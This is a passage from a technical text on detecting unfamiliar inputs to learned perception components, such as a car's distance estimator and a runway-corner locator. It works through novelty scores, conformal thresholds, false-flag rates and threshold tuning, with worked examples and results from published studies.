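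In a more worrying experiment from the same paper, a model was trained to diagnose gearbox faults from vibration data recorded under low load. Under high load its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5%, yet the reconstruction score had an AUROC of only 58%. The distance between the latent variables and their average for the predicted class did better, at 70%, but would still make a poor detector. Accuracy can thus fall sharply even when the score changes little.

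### Boxes and Mahalanobis distances, worked by hand

The learned component already computes features of its own. A check can read these activations, the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer, instead of running another network. Take an invented classifier whose last hidden layer has only two neurons, and suppose that five training images of one class produced these activations:

$$(3,4),\quad (4,3),\quad (5,5),\quad (6,7),\quad (7,6).$$

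When one neuron's output is high, the other's is high too. During operation two new images produce $P = (7,3)$ and $Q = (8,8)$.

A box monitor stores the lowest and highest values of each neuron. Both neurons range from 3 to 7, so the box is $[3,7]\times[3,7]$. $P$ lies on a corner and passes. $Q$ lies outside, and the box would have to grow by 50% in each direction to include it.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the neurons vary together. It needs the mean of the training activations, $\mu = (5,5)$, and their covariance matrix:

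$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.44}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1.6 \\ -1.6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two neurons, and the 1.6 records that they rise and fall together. For an activation vector $v$, the squared distance is $d^2(v) = (v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)$. With deviations $a$ and $b$ from the mean, this becomes

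$$d^2 = \frac{2a^2 - 3.2\,ab + 2b^2}{1.44}.$$

$P$ deviates by $(2,-2)$, so $d^2 = 28.8/1.44 = 20$. $Q$ deviates by $(3,3)$, so $d^2 = 7.2/1.44 = 5$. The four outer training points each have $d^2 = 2.5$.

| Image | Activations | Box | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer training images | for example (7,6) | inside | 2.5 |
| P | (7,3) | inside | 20 |
| Q | (8,8) | outside | 5 |

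The two methods rank the images in opposite order. $Q$ follows the pattern of the training data but lies slightly beyond it, while $P$ combines individually normal values in a way that breaks the pattern. Whether either image should raise an alarm depends on whether the classifier labels it correctly, which neither score measures.

### Boxes in practice

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) build a monitor from the training images that the network classifies correctly. They divide the activations of each class into clusters and put a box around each cluster. During operation, the monitor looks up the boxes for the predicted class and rejects the prediction if the activations lie outside all of them. Storing a box for $d$ neurons takes $2d$ numbers, and checking it takes at most $2d$ comparisons, regardless of the number of training images.

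Such a monitor never rejects an image used to build its boxes. But a single extreme training image permanently stretches a box, and boxes built from little data are too tight. Henzinger and colleagues found their boxes too tight for German traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 images per class, so they allowed coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

They also tried "octagons", which add limits on the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. In the toy example, the difference between the two neurons is at most 1 in training and 4 for $P$, so an octagon would detect $P$. However, monitoring more layers apparently helped more than describing one layer precisely. In their test on handwritten digits, boxes on four layers detected more novel digits than octagons on one layer, with fewer false warnings and much less computation.

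### Mahalanobis distances in practice

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score for neural networks. They compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share, and score an image by its distance from the nearest class:

$$A_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

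where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations. With 1,024 neurons the matrix has about a million entries, which is small compared with most vision networks.

The paper's best results depend on two additions to this formula. Lee and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object and used images of house numbers as novel inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5% of the novel ones. An older method called ODIN, which sharpens the classifier's confidence, detected 86.6%. Slightly altering each image in the direction that lowers its score, which takes an extra backward pass through the network, raised the Mahalanobis result to 92.3%. Combining the scores from several layers instead, with weights fitted on validation examples, raised it to 91.5%, and using both additions raised it to 96.4%.

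The formula also requires classes, which a distance estimator doesn't have. Engineers could group the training images by distance, say in steps of 10 metres, and treat each group as a class. They could also use a single mean for all the images, but that may work badly if images at 10 and 90 metres produce very different activations.

Any score computed from the component's own activations can miss novelty that those activations do not reflect. A network trained to estimate distance may not retain information that did not help with that task. For example, a car twice the normal size at 40 metres might produce nearly the same activations as a normal car at 20 metres. The activations would then look familiar, and the network would estimate half the true distance.

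### Softmax confidence and energy

The cheapest scores for a classifier come from its final outputs. The network produces a number $o_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these into values that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{o_j}}, \qquad A_{\mathrm{soft}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c .$$

The energy score uses the same outputs without normalising them:

$$A_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_c e^{o_c}.$$

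Suppose a familiar image gives the logits $(10, 2)$ and a novel one gives $(2, -6)$. The softmax confidence is 0.9997 for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy scores are about $-10$ and $-2$, so they distinguish the novel image from the familiar one. This works only if novel images tend to give smaller logits.

Softmax confidence requires no stored data beyond a threshold, but it is a weak novelty score because training doesn't teach a network to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. When Henzinger and colleagues trained a classifier on three kinds of clothing and showed it a fourth, it usually assigned the new items to one of the known kinds with confidence close to 1.

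*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple scores based on class probabilities were the best at detecting ordinary misclassifications. These are errors on familiar inputs rather than novel ones, such as a traffic sign that a network failed to learn despite having enough data. A distance estimator with a single output, such as one used for a car's braking, has no softmax values, so these scores are unavailable unless its designers change the network.

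### General pretrained encoders

Many recent vision systems start from an encoder pretrained by others on a very large image collection. Its features describe far more than one task requires, so they should miss less novelty than those of a specialised network. For a novelty check, engineers run their training images through the encoder once, store the features or a summary of them, and score each new image by its nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance from the stored data.

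An encoder that classifies more accurately can still produce a worse novelty score. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two pretrained networks that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their accuracies were 87.1% and 84.5%. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the more accurate network also accepted 58.2% of the images from a set of unfamiliar objects, while the other accepted only 31.3%.

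They trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. In the first network this length varies a great deal from class to class and from image to image, which contradicts the assumption behind the shared covariance matrix. Images with long feature vectors get high scores and images with short ones get low scores, whether or not they are familiar. Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each vector by its length before doing anything else:

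$$\tilde\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}.$$

Across 44 ImageNet models this improved the Mahalanobis score consistently. The best combination they report still let through 18.4% of the unfamiliar objects.

The same analysis explains why plain black or single-colour images often pass the unnormalised Mahalanobis check. An image with little variation produces small activations and hence a short feature vector. This matters for vehicles because a covered lens produces such images. Normalising helps, but a lower limit on brightness or entropy would catch them with very little computation.

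No score is best for every encoder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores on two kinds of network, using novel images at increasing distances from the training set. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the novel images were close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive further away. On fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, most of the best scores measured how badly a low-dimensional summary reproduces the features.

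They also tried to predict which scores would work well for a given classifier without using any novel data. Their predictor uses only measurements of how tightly the training features cluster by class. When they fitted it to one type of convolutional network and applied it to another, its shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55 to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. This evidence is indirect for a vehicle, because they worked with small photographs of objects, not weather or sensor faults.

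### Comparing a scene with words

Some encoders also handle text. CLIP, for instance, places images and captions in the same feature space, so that a photograph of a wet road lies close to the words "a wet road". A check can store captions for the covered contexts and compute

$$A_{\mathrm{text}}(x) = 1 - \max_{t}\, \cos\big(e_{\mathrm{image}}(x),\, e_{\mathrm{text}}(t)\big),$$

where $t$ runs over the captions and the cosine measures how closely two feature vectors align. The attraction is that engineers can declare a context in words. But the result may depend on which version of the encoder they use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP to rank whole datasets by their distance from the training data. Three versions of CLIP largely agreed when the measure compared images with images, but the measure that compared images with text was unstable, so they never relied on it alone.

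A vision-language model that writes text could describe the scene instead, for example as "cones across the right lane, worker waving traffic to the left". The system would then compare this description with the written list of covered contexts. This might help with scenes where familiar objects are arranged in a new way, like the lane closures that Waymo's cars drove into. The alarm would also come with a readable reason.

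Turning descriptions into a novelty score is awkward, though. One could run the model several times and count how often it classifies the scene as not covered in training, but the runs are not independent. They use the same image and weights, so a model that misses the cones once will probably miss them again. Such models are also large, so a car would probably run one about once a second and use a faster score in between.

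### Features that a landing system relies on

A score can also measure whether an image contains the evidence a prediction needs, rather than how unusual the image is. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues do this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, with a network that locates the four corners of a runway in images from an approaching aircraft.

The network is a vision transformer. It divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch by a vector $z$ of 384 numbers. Single entries of $z$ have no clear meaning, so the researchers fit a dictionary of 512 directions $d_j$ and write each vector as a combination of at most eight of them:

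$$z \approx \sum_{j=1}^{512} x_j d_j, \qquad \text{with at most eight } x_j \neq 0 .$$

Some directions correspond to things a person can recognise, such as threshold markings or the edges of the tarmac. Others respond to the look of a particular image source. The dataset combines images from two simulators and two satellite services. The researchers call a direction contentful if it is active about equally often in all four sources, and stylistic otherwise. They set the cutoff at the median, so half of the directions count as contentful by definition.

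For the run-time check they summarise each image in one vector, giving more weight to the patches that matter most for the prediction, and record which directions are active in it. With $a_j = 1$ for an active direction and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability that the image is within the model's scope is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j)}}, \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0,$$

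and $1-\hat p(x)$ can serve as the novelty score. Because of the constraints, the check rejects an image by default, and each relevant feature it finds can only raise the probability. A penalty on the weights $\beta_j$ removes most directions. About 34 of the 512 remained, of which 78% were contentful, and the AUROC was 96%.

That figure comes from an easy test. The out-of-scope images were crops in which all four runway corners lay outside the frame, so the score only had to separate images with a runway from images without one. The figure does not show how well the score detects fog or unfamiliar airports. The researchers also report that the network's final step placed 82% of its weight on contentful directions. A high share does not guarantee that a network generalises well, however. A second network, which they trained from scratch, had a share of 80%, but its average test error was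 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

Still, the design has the advantage that a strange cloud need not raise the score as long as the runway features are present, though for the same reason a lorry on the runway may not raise it either. An extra feature can never lower $\hat p$, and would matter only if it displaced the runway features from the eight that the dictionary allows.

### Comparing a batch of readings with the training data

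Some shifts show up only over many readings. In the example of the pedestrian detector in a country with more pedestrians, every single image may look ordinary. SafeML, a collection of statistical measures for monitoring learned components, compares a recent batch with the training data as a whole. As *Keep your Distance* (2022) explains, its measures use the empirical cumulative distribution function $F(v)$, the share of readings with a value of at most $v$. The simplest distance of this type is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two such functions:

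$$D = \max_v \big| F_{\mathrm{train}}(v) - F_{\mathrm{recent}}(v) \big| .$$

Suppose 90% of the training images contained at most three pedestrians, but only 50% of the last 200 images did. Then $D$ is at least 0.4. SafeML collects readings in a buffer, computes such distances and uses resampling to estimate whether chance could explain them. If the distance is below the user's threshold, the system keeps relying on the learned component.

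The check requires the distribution of each variable in the training data. It also sorts the batch, which is quick. For images, the variables should probably be features rather than pixels. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a version by Farhad and colleagues that computes the distances on the last layer and the latent features of the monitored network.

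In a vehicle, the main difficulty is again that consecutive readings resemble each other. The last 200 frames come from a few seconds on one road, so even if training fully covered that road, the batch will differ from the training data as a whole. Engineers can instead compare the batch with other short stretches of driving. They can also spread the readings over hours, but then the check is too slow for a sudden storm. A check that compares each variable separately will also miss new combinations of familiar values.

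### Motion and order in time

A batch distance doesn't depend on the order of the readings, but for some faults the order matters. Kaur and colleagues give the examples of a stuck camera that repeats one image and a skidding car. Each frame of the skid might come from normal driving, and only the sequence shows that the car is sliding. Both the VAE and the β-VAE did badly on the stuck camera.

In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) train an autoencoder on optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image between frames, so that it learns what normal motion looks like. The method is therefore sensitive to changes over time, but it works only with cameras.

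CODiT, the method of Kaur and colleagues, relies on a puzzle. It takes a window of 16 frames and processes it as follows:

1. It picks one of five changes at random: doubling the speed, shuffling the frames, reversing them, reversing only the second half, or leaving the window as it is.
2. It applies the change and passes the result to a network that has learned, on normal driving, to tell which change it was.
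3. The score is $-\ln p_g$, where $p_g$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer $g$. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3.
4. It repeats this, 20 times in the main experiments, and combines the results after turning each score into a conformal p-value.

On unfamiliar sequences the network guesses badly and the scores rise. It is easy to see why this works for a stuck camera. If all 16 frames are identical, all five changes produce the same window, so the network must give the same answer every time. Whatever probabilities it assigns, its average score over the five changes can't be lower than $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. (For this particular fault, checking whether successive frames are exactly equal would be far cheaper.)

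The method also did well on weather, which a single frame can reveal. These are the AUROC values from Kaur and colleagues' comparison:

| Added condition | VAE | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 52% | 41% | 86% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 53% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Night | 51% | 96% | 75% | 99% |

The test drives were copies of 27 clear-weather drives with artificial weather added, so these values may not hold in real weather. On real recordings of skidding cars, a version with five repetitions reached 91%. It reached 85 to 88% when it had only three kinds of change to choose from, which suggests that a harder task improves detection.

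CODiT can also handle other sensors if engineers find suitable ways to alter the data. For recordings of people's walking rhythm, Kaur and colleagues used frequency filters instead of shuffling and reversing. But CODiT has to run a video network many times per window, and it can't give a first score until the first window is full.

### Choosing a score

None of these scores can detect concept shift, such as worn brake pads, from the inputs alone. For shifts that do alter the readings, it makes sense to combine scores that need little compute and miss different cases. The braking car might use limits on brightness and entropy for a blocked camera, a normalised Mahalanobis distance on general features for unfamiliar scenes, and a comparison of successive frames for a stuck image. Each added score brings more false flags, so it is worth including only if it catches something the others miss.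 Published results disagree, most clearly for the VAE in rain and in fog, so engineers should test any candidate on the uncovered contexts they expect the machine to meet.

| Score | Stored data | Work per reading | Better suited to | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image statistics | Two limits per statistic | One pass over the pixels | Darkness, glare, a covered lens | New objects, small smears |
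| Nearest neighbours on features | One vector per training image | Encoder pass and a search | Data with several clusters | Stray training images |
| VAE reconstruction | Network weights | Encoder pass, one decoder pass per sample | Added detail, such as rain streaks | Fog and darkness |
| β-VAE | Weights, map from latent variables to factors | Encoder pass | Naming a labelled factor | Unlabelled or entangled factors |
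| VAE for regression | Network weights | As for the VAE, plus a prediction and perhaps a relevance pass | Missing distances, unusual sizes | Changed load on a gearbox |
| Deep SVDD | Weights and one centre | One network pass | Rain, on a small computer | Gives no reason |
| Boxes on activations | Two limits per neuron and box | Comparisons only | New classes of object | New combinations within the limits |
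| Mahalanobis distance | Class means, one matrix | One matrix product | New classes of object | Blank images, unless normalised |
| Softmax or energy | None | Almost none | Errors on familiar inputs (softmax) | Confident errors, distance estimators |
| Required features (landing system) | Dictionary and weights | Sparse coding of one vector | Missing evidence, such as no runway | Extra objects |
| Batch distance (SafeML) | Training distribution per variable | Sorting a batch | Changed frequencies | Sudden events, similar frames |
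| Time order (CODiT) | Video network weights | Up to 20 network passes per window | Skids, a stuck camera, weather | High cost, waits for a full window |

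## Setting the threshold for a single reading

Whichever novelty score engineers choose, they have to decide how high it must be to flag a reading. A squared distance of 20 may be ordinary for one network and extreme for another, so engineers usually compare the new score with those of the calibration set.

### Ranking a new score among covered ones

Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the calibration scores and $a_{\text{new}}$ the score of the new reading. The conformal p-value is

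$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : a_i \ge a_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one. The check flags the reading if $p \le \alpha$, for some chosen threshold $\alpha$ such as 1%. For example, with calibration scores of 2, 3, 5 and 9 and a new score of 7, only the 9 is as high, so $p = 2/5 = 0.4$.

If the new reading comes from a covered context, the probability of a flag is at most $\alpha$. The only assumption behind this guarantee is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random values as exchangeable if every ordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they aren't independent, because a card that has been dealt can't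 appear again.

The proof uses only ranks:

1. Put the new score together with the $n$ calibration scores, and suppose for simplicity that no two are equal.
2. Because every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Each rank has probability $1/(n+1)$.
3. If the new score is the $r$-th highest, then $r-1$ calibration scores exceed it, so $p = r/(n+1)$.
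4. So $p \le \alpha$ exactly when the new score is among the $k$ highest, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. The probability of that is $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$.

Ties can only raise $p$, so they make flags rarer. The argument holds whatever the shape of the score distribution and however good or bad the novelty score is. By contrast, Dario and colleagues fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to each of four image properties and set limits at extreme quantiles such as 1%. This also works with few images, but the false-flag rate is only as accurate as the tail of the fitted curve.

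The "plus one" counts the new reading itself. Without it, a reading that scores above all $n$ calibration scores would get a p-value of 0, even though one in every $n+1$ covered readings scores that high on average. Cai and Koutsoukos omit it, which makes little difference with their 2,040 calibration images. At a 1% threshold, the average false-flag rate is 1.03% without the plus one and 0.98% with it. But with only 127 calibration images, as in their steering experiment, the rates at the same threshold would be 1.6% and 0.8%.

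### No guarantee of detection

The bound applies only to false flags in covered contexts, not to how often the check flags uncovered ones. A check that assigned random scores without using the camera data would still satisfy the bound, because it would flag 1% of covered readings, but it would also flag only 1% of uncovered ones.

The share of novel readings that a threshold catches depends on how far their scores lie above those of familiar readings, and even a check with a high AUROC can miss many of them. Suppose familiar and novel scores are normally distributed with the same spread. An AUROC of 95% then means that novel scores average 2.33 standard deviations higher than familiar ones. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar readings also lies 2.33 standard deviations above the familiar average, so it catches only half of the novel readings. With an AUROC of 90%, it would catch about 30%.

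A small p-value is also not the probability that the context is covered. An uncovered context can produce one, but so can a rare image from a covered context or a calibration set that was never exchangeable with the new readings.

### About 720 false flags an hour

The braking car takes 20 readings a second, or 72,000 an hour. At a 1% threshold, that means about 720 false flags an hour in fully covered conditions, or one every five seconds on average. The flags will come in bunches, because a road sign that raises the score in one frame usually raises it in the next few. The bunching doesn't change the expected number.

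A stricter threshold requires more calibration data. With $n$ calibration readings, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a check with fewer than 99 can never flag anything at a 1% threshold. Limiting false flags to one an hour would require a threshold of 1 in 72,000, and so at least 71,999 calibration readings. That threshold would also miss more of the uncovered readings. This is the main reason for combining several readings before raising an alarm.

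When a system uses several scores, such as the four image statistics, their false flags can add up. Engineers can give each of the four scores a quarter of the false-flag allowance, or combine them into one number, such as the lowest p-value, and calibrate that number on fresh covered readings. The second option usually wastes less of the allowance because the scores often flag the same images.

### The luck of one calibration set

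The 1% bound holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A car's threshold comes from just one of those sets, so it stays a little too high or too low for as long as the car uses it.

Bates, Candès and colleagues describe this effect in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the realised false-flag rate, given the calibration set, follows a beta distribution:

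$$\text{rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor .$$

With 2,040 images and a 1% threshold, $k = 20$. The false-flag rate then has a mean of 0.98% and a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. For 95% of calibration sets, it will lie between about 0.6% and 1.45%, so a particular car might produce from 430 to 1,040 false flags an hour. The relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so halving it takes four times as many images.

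Engineers who want to be confident that the false-alarm rate stays within 1% with their own calibration set can choose a stricter threshold. At the 1% threshold, the check flags any reading that scores above the 20th-highest calibration score. If they use the 15th-highest instead, the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets falls to 0.73%, and the true rate exceeds 1% for only about 9% of sets. This works for one threshold chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues derive larger p-values that are valid for all thresholds at once, so engineers can adjust the threshold later. With 1,000 calibration readings and 90% confidence, their method raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

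These results require independent scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone is not enough, because if the scores are dependent, the calibration quantile may not approach the true quantile as the calibration set grows.

Video frames are a clear case of dependence. One of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated stops took 140 frames, so a set of 2,040 could come from as few as 15 stops. Suppose it came from 15 stops of 136 frames each, with a correlation of 0.37 between two frames of the same stop in whether they exceed the threshold. The formula given earlier for correlated frames then leaves only about 40 effectively independent examples, and the standard deviation of the false-flag rate becomes approximately

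$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{40}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. That is larger than the 1% the engineers were aiming for. One such calibration set might lead to almost no false flags and another to several thousand an hour, and both would contain 2,040 images.

A cleaner method is to take one random frame from each calibration drive. If the calibration drives and a new drive are exchangeable, then these frames and a random frame from the new drive are too, and the rank argument holds again. But a 1% threshold then requires at least 99 calibration drives.

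### Separate thresholds for known contexts

A single threshold can also give very different false-flag rates in different covered contexts. Suppose 90% of the calibration images come from daytime and 10% from night, and night images tend to score higher. The threshold might flag 0.2% of the day images and 8.2% of the night images, for an overall rate of 1%. The car would produce 144 false flags an hour by day and about 5,900 by night. By day, the threshold would also miss novel readings that a threshold set on day images alone would catch.

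Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to avoid this when there are only a few contexts. They compute a separate quantile for each context from that context's calibration data alone, so the guarantee holds within each one. The car would rank a night reading only against other night readings. This method requires a way to tell the contexts apart during operation, such as a clock or a light sensor.

Setting a separate threshold for each context leaves fewer calibration images for each one. The night threshold would be based on 204 of the 2,040 images, so the standard deviation of its false-flag rate would be about 0.7 percentage points even if the images were independent. Splitting further by rain and road type would soon leave some combinations with fewer than 99 images.

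The check should look up the cell in the context table before applying a threshold, and treat an empty cell as uncovered. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity for a group without calibration data, but they are mainly concerned with prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true answer. An infinite threshold is cautious for an interval because it makes the interval infinitely wide. In a novelty check, no score could exceed an infinite threshold, so the check would pass every reading in a context nobody had calibrated.

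Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method for building prediction intervals can guarantee the right rate at every exact value of a continuous variable, such as light level, whatever the distribution of the data, without giving useless intervals. Engineers therefore have to divide such variables into ranges, and the guarantee holds only on average within each range.

### When uncovered contexts are rare

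Even a check with a low false-flag rate can produce mostly false flags. Let $\pi$ be the share of readings that come from uncovered contexts, $d$ the share of those that the check flags, and $\alpha$ the false-flag rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged reading is really from an uncovered context is

$$P(\text{uncovered} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Take $\alpha = 1\%$ and a generous $d = 90\%$. If one reading in a thousand comes from an uncovered context, the result is $0.0009/(0.0009+0.00999)$, or about 8%. The other 92% of flags are false. Over 1,000 hours of driving, the numbers look like this:

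| Hours in uncovered contexts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 648,000 | 712,800 | 52% |
| 1 | 64,800 | 719,280 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 6,480 | 719,928 | 99% |

Raising the detection rate hardly reduces the share of false flags. Even if the check flagged every uncovered reading, 91% of the flags in the middle row would be false. Lowering the false-flag rate helps much more, as long as the detection rate doesn't fall drastically. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and $d = 70\%$, 59% of the flags in that row would be false.

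The calculation treats each flag separately. The check flags nine in ten readings in the uncovered hour and one in a hundred elsewhere, so a long run of flags is much stronger evidence than a single flag.

For a batch of recorded readings, engineers can directly limit the expected share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for running many tests at once, works with conformal p-values. Given a chosen limit $q$, the procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th p-value is at most $rq/m$, and flags the readings with the $r$ lowest p-values. If the covered readings are independent of one another and of the calibration data, the expected share of flags that are false is at most $q$.

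But this procedure needs a lot of calibration data. With 2,040 calibration images, no p-value can be lower than $1/2041$, so for an hour of 72,000 readings and $q = 10\%$, the procedure flags either nothing or at least 353 readings. A novel object in view for only a few seconds would probably go unflagged, however high its scores. Even with more data, the guarantee wouldn't strictly apply, because video frames are not independent.

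The rarity of novel readings causes a different problem for detectors that keep learning during operation. Some store the most unusual readings as examples of novelty and compare later readings with these examples. If novel readings are rare and come in bursts, many batches contain none, and the detector stores unusual but covered readings instead. According to *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the false-flag rate can then drift arbitrarily far from its target. In such conditions, the detector's AUROC was as much as 16 percentage points lower with learning on than with it off. The paper's remedy is to store a reading only if it meets a fixed standard of evidence that doesn't depend on what the detector has already stored.

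### Tuning the threshold on known threats

A conformal threshold is set using only covered data. If engineers have examples of inputs on which the learned component fails, they could instead choose the threshold that best separates failures from correct predictions. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the threat in operation differs from those used to tune the threshold.

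They built 24 monitors by combining three image collections, two classifier networks for each, and four scores (Mahalanobis distance, boxes on activations, softmax confidence and energy). The monitors' task was to reject misclassified images, whether novel or not. Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time:

- three collections of images with unfamiliar classes
- changes in brightness, pixelation and blur
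- three adversarial attacks, which alter images slightly in order to fool the classifier

For each of these 216 cases, Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold on four different sets. The first contained only ordinary images, including some that the classifier got wrong. The second added examples of the actual threat to these images, the third added examples of the eight other threats instead, and the fourth added examples of all nine. They then tested each threshold on new ordinary images and new examples of the actual threat.

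Tuning means trying every possible threshold and keeping the one with the best value of some measure. The measures combine three quantities. Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts, and precision is the share of rejected predictions that really were wrong. The two candidates were

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \cdot \text{specificity}} .$$

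In 116 of 864 experiments, plain F1 led to a threshold that rejected every test image. This can happen when most tuning examples are errors. If 80% are errors, rejecting everything gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 80% and a high F1 of 0.89. The g-mean of the same threshold is zero because its specificity is zero. To avoid this problem with F1, Dang and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller group until the two groups were roughly balanced.

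Dang and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on ordinary images plus the actual threat did best. Adding the other eight threats made them worse, and with those included, the presence of the actual threat made no significant difference. When the actual threat was unknown, adding other threats helped if the measure was balanced F1 but hurt if it was g-mean. They then compared the better version of each approach. Ordinary images alone with g-mean scored higher on g-mean and tied on F1, so they recommend that combination when the threat is unknown.

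One of their examples shows how much the choice matters. It uses a Mahalanobis score and an adversarial attack, and the AUROC is 85% throughout because only the threshold changes:

| Tuning set | Measure | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images | Balanced F1 | 97% | 55% |
| Ordinary images and actual threat | Balanced F1 | 91% | 68% |
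| Ordinary images and other threats | Balanced F1 | 94% | 65% |
| Ordinary images | g-mean | 91% | 68% |
| Ordinary images and actual threat | g-mean | 88% | 71% |
| Ordinary images and other threats | g-mean | 61% | 84% |

With the same score, the monitor misses from 3% to 39% of the errors. Dang and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the variety of the other threats. Some changed images score as highly unusual even though the classifier still gets them right, and choosing the threshold by g-mean raises it so that the monitor doesn't reject them.

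They also tested the customary rule of setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. Thresholds tuned with g-mean did better on recall, F1 and g-mean for all four tuning sets. The 95% rule did better on precision and specificity, as expected, because it limits rejections of correct predictions. Researchers still use the 95% point to compare scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), for example, reports the share of novel images accepted at that setting. The 95% point is reasonable for comparisons, but as an operating threshold it would give the braking car 3,600 false flags an hour.

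The g-mean thresholds would be even less suitable for a single camera frame, because they reject 16 to 32% of correct predictions in the example. Dang and colleagues' monitors make one decision per image, and g-mean gives equal weight to recall and specificity. A car makes 72,000 decisions an hour and can wait for several flags, so it makes more sense to set the false-flag rate first and then measure how many example threats the check detects at that rate.

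### Creating novelty from the training data

The score itself often has settings to tune, and these raise the same problem. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of novel images for tuning can change which detector performs best. Their alternative, which needs no outside images, is to remove some classes from the training data, retrain the network on the rest, and tune the detector to recognise the removed classes as novel. They repeat this with different random selections of classes and average the results.

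Tuning a detector on classes removed from training, rather than on random noise, helps more when the detector has many settings. For a nearest-neighbour score with one setting, the two methods gave average AUROCs within a percentage point of each other in tests on two collections of small photographs. For a detector with seven settings, noise worked much worse. In one test, with handwritten digits as the novel images, the detector's AUROC was 52% after tuning on noise and 79% after tuning on removed classes. Removed classes don't always work as well as a well-chosen set of outside images. On the largest collection, when the novel images were very different, the same detector reached 92% after tuning on removed classes and 95% after tuning on outside images.

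Mondal and colleagues worked only with classifiers, and their method requires retraining the network many times, but engineers could apply it to contexts instead of classes. For the braking car, they could retrain the distance estimator and the novelty score on precipitation settings from 0 to 15, calibrate a 1% threshold on that range, and count how many images with settings between 15 and 20 are flagged. This would give a first estimate of detection just beyond the data, though not for fog or an unfamiliar vehicle.

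## Deciding over time: dwell times and detection delay

At a 1% threshold, the braking car gets about 720 false flags an hour on roads that its training data cover. If it braked at every flag, it would be useless and probably dangerous to the traffic behind. The check therefore raises an alarm only after the evidence of novelty has persisted for a set time, called the alarm dwell time.

The detection delay is longer than the dwell time. It runs from when the car enters an uncovered context to the alarm, so it also includes the time before the readings start to look novel and the time the computer needs to score them. A longer dwell time reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. How much delay is necessary depends on the rule for combining readings, and even more on how similar consecutive readings are.

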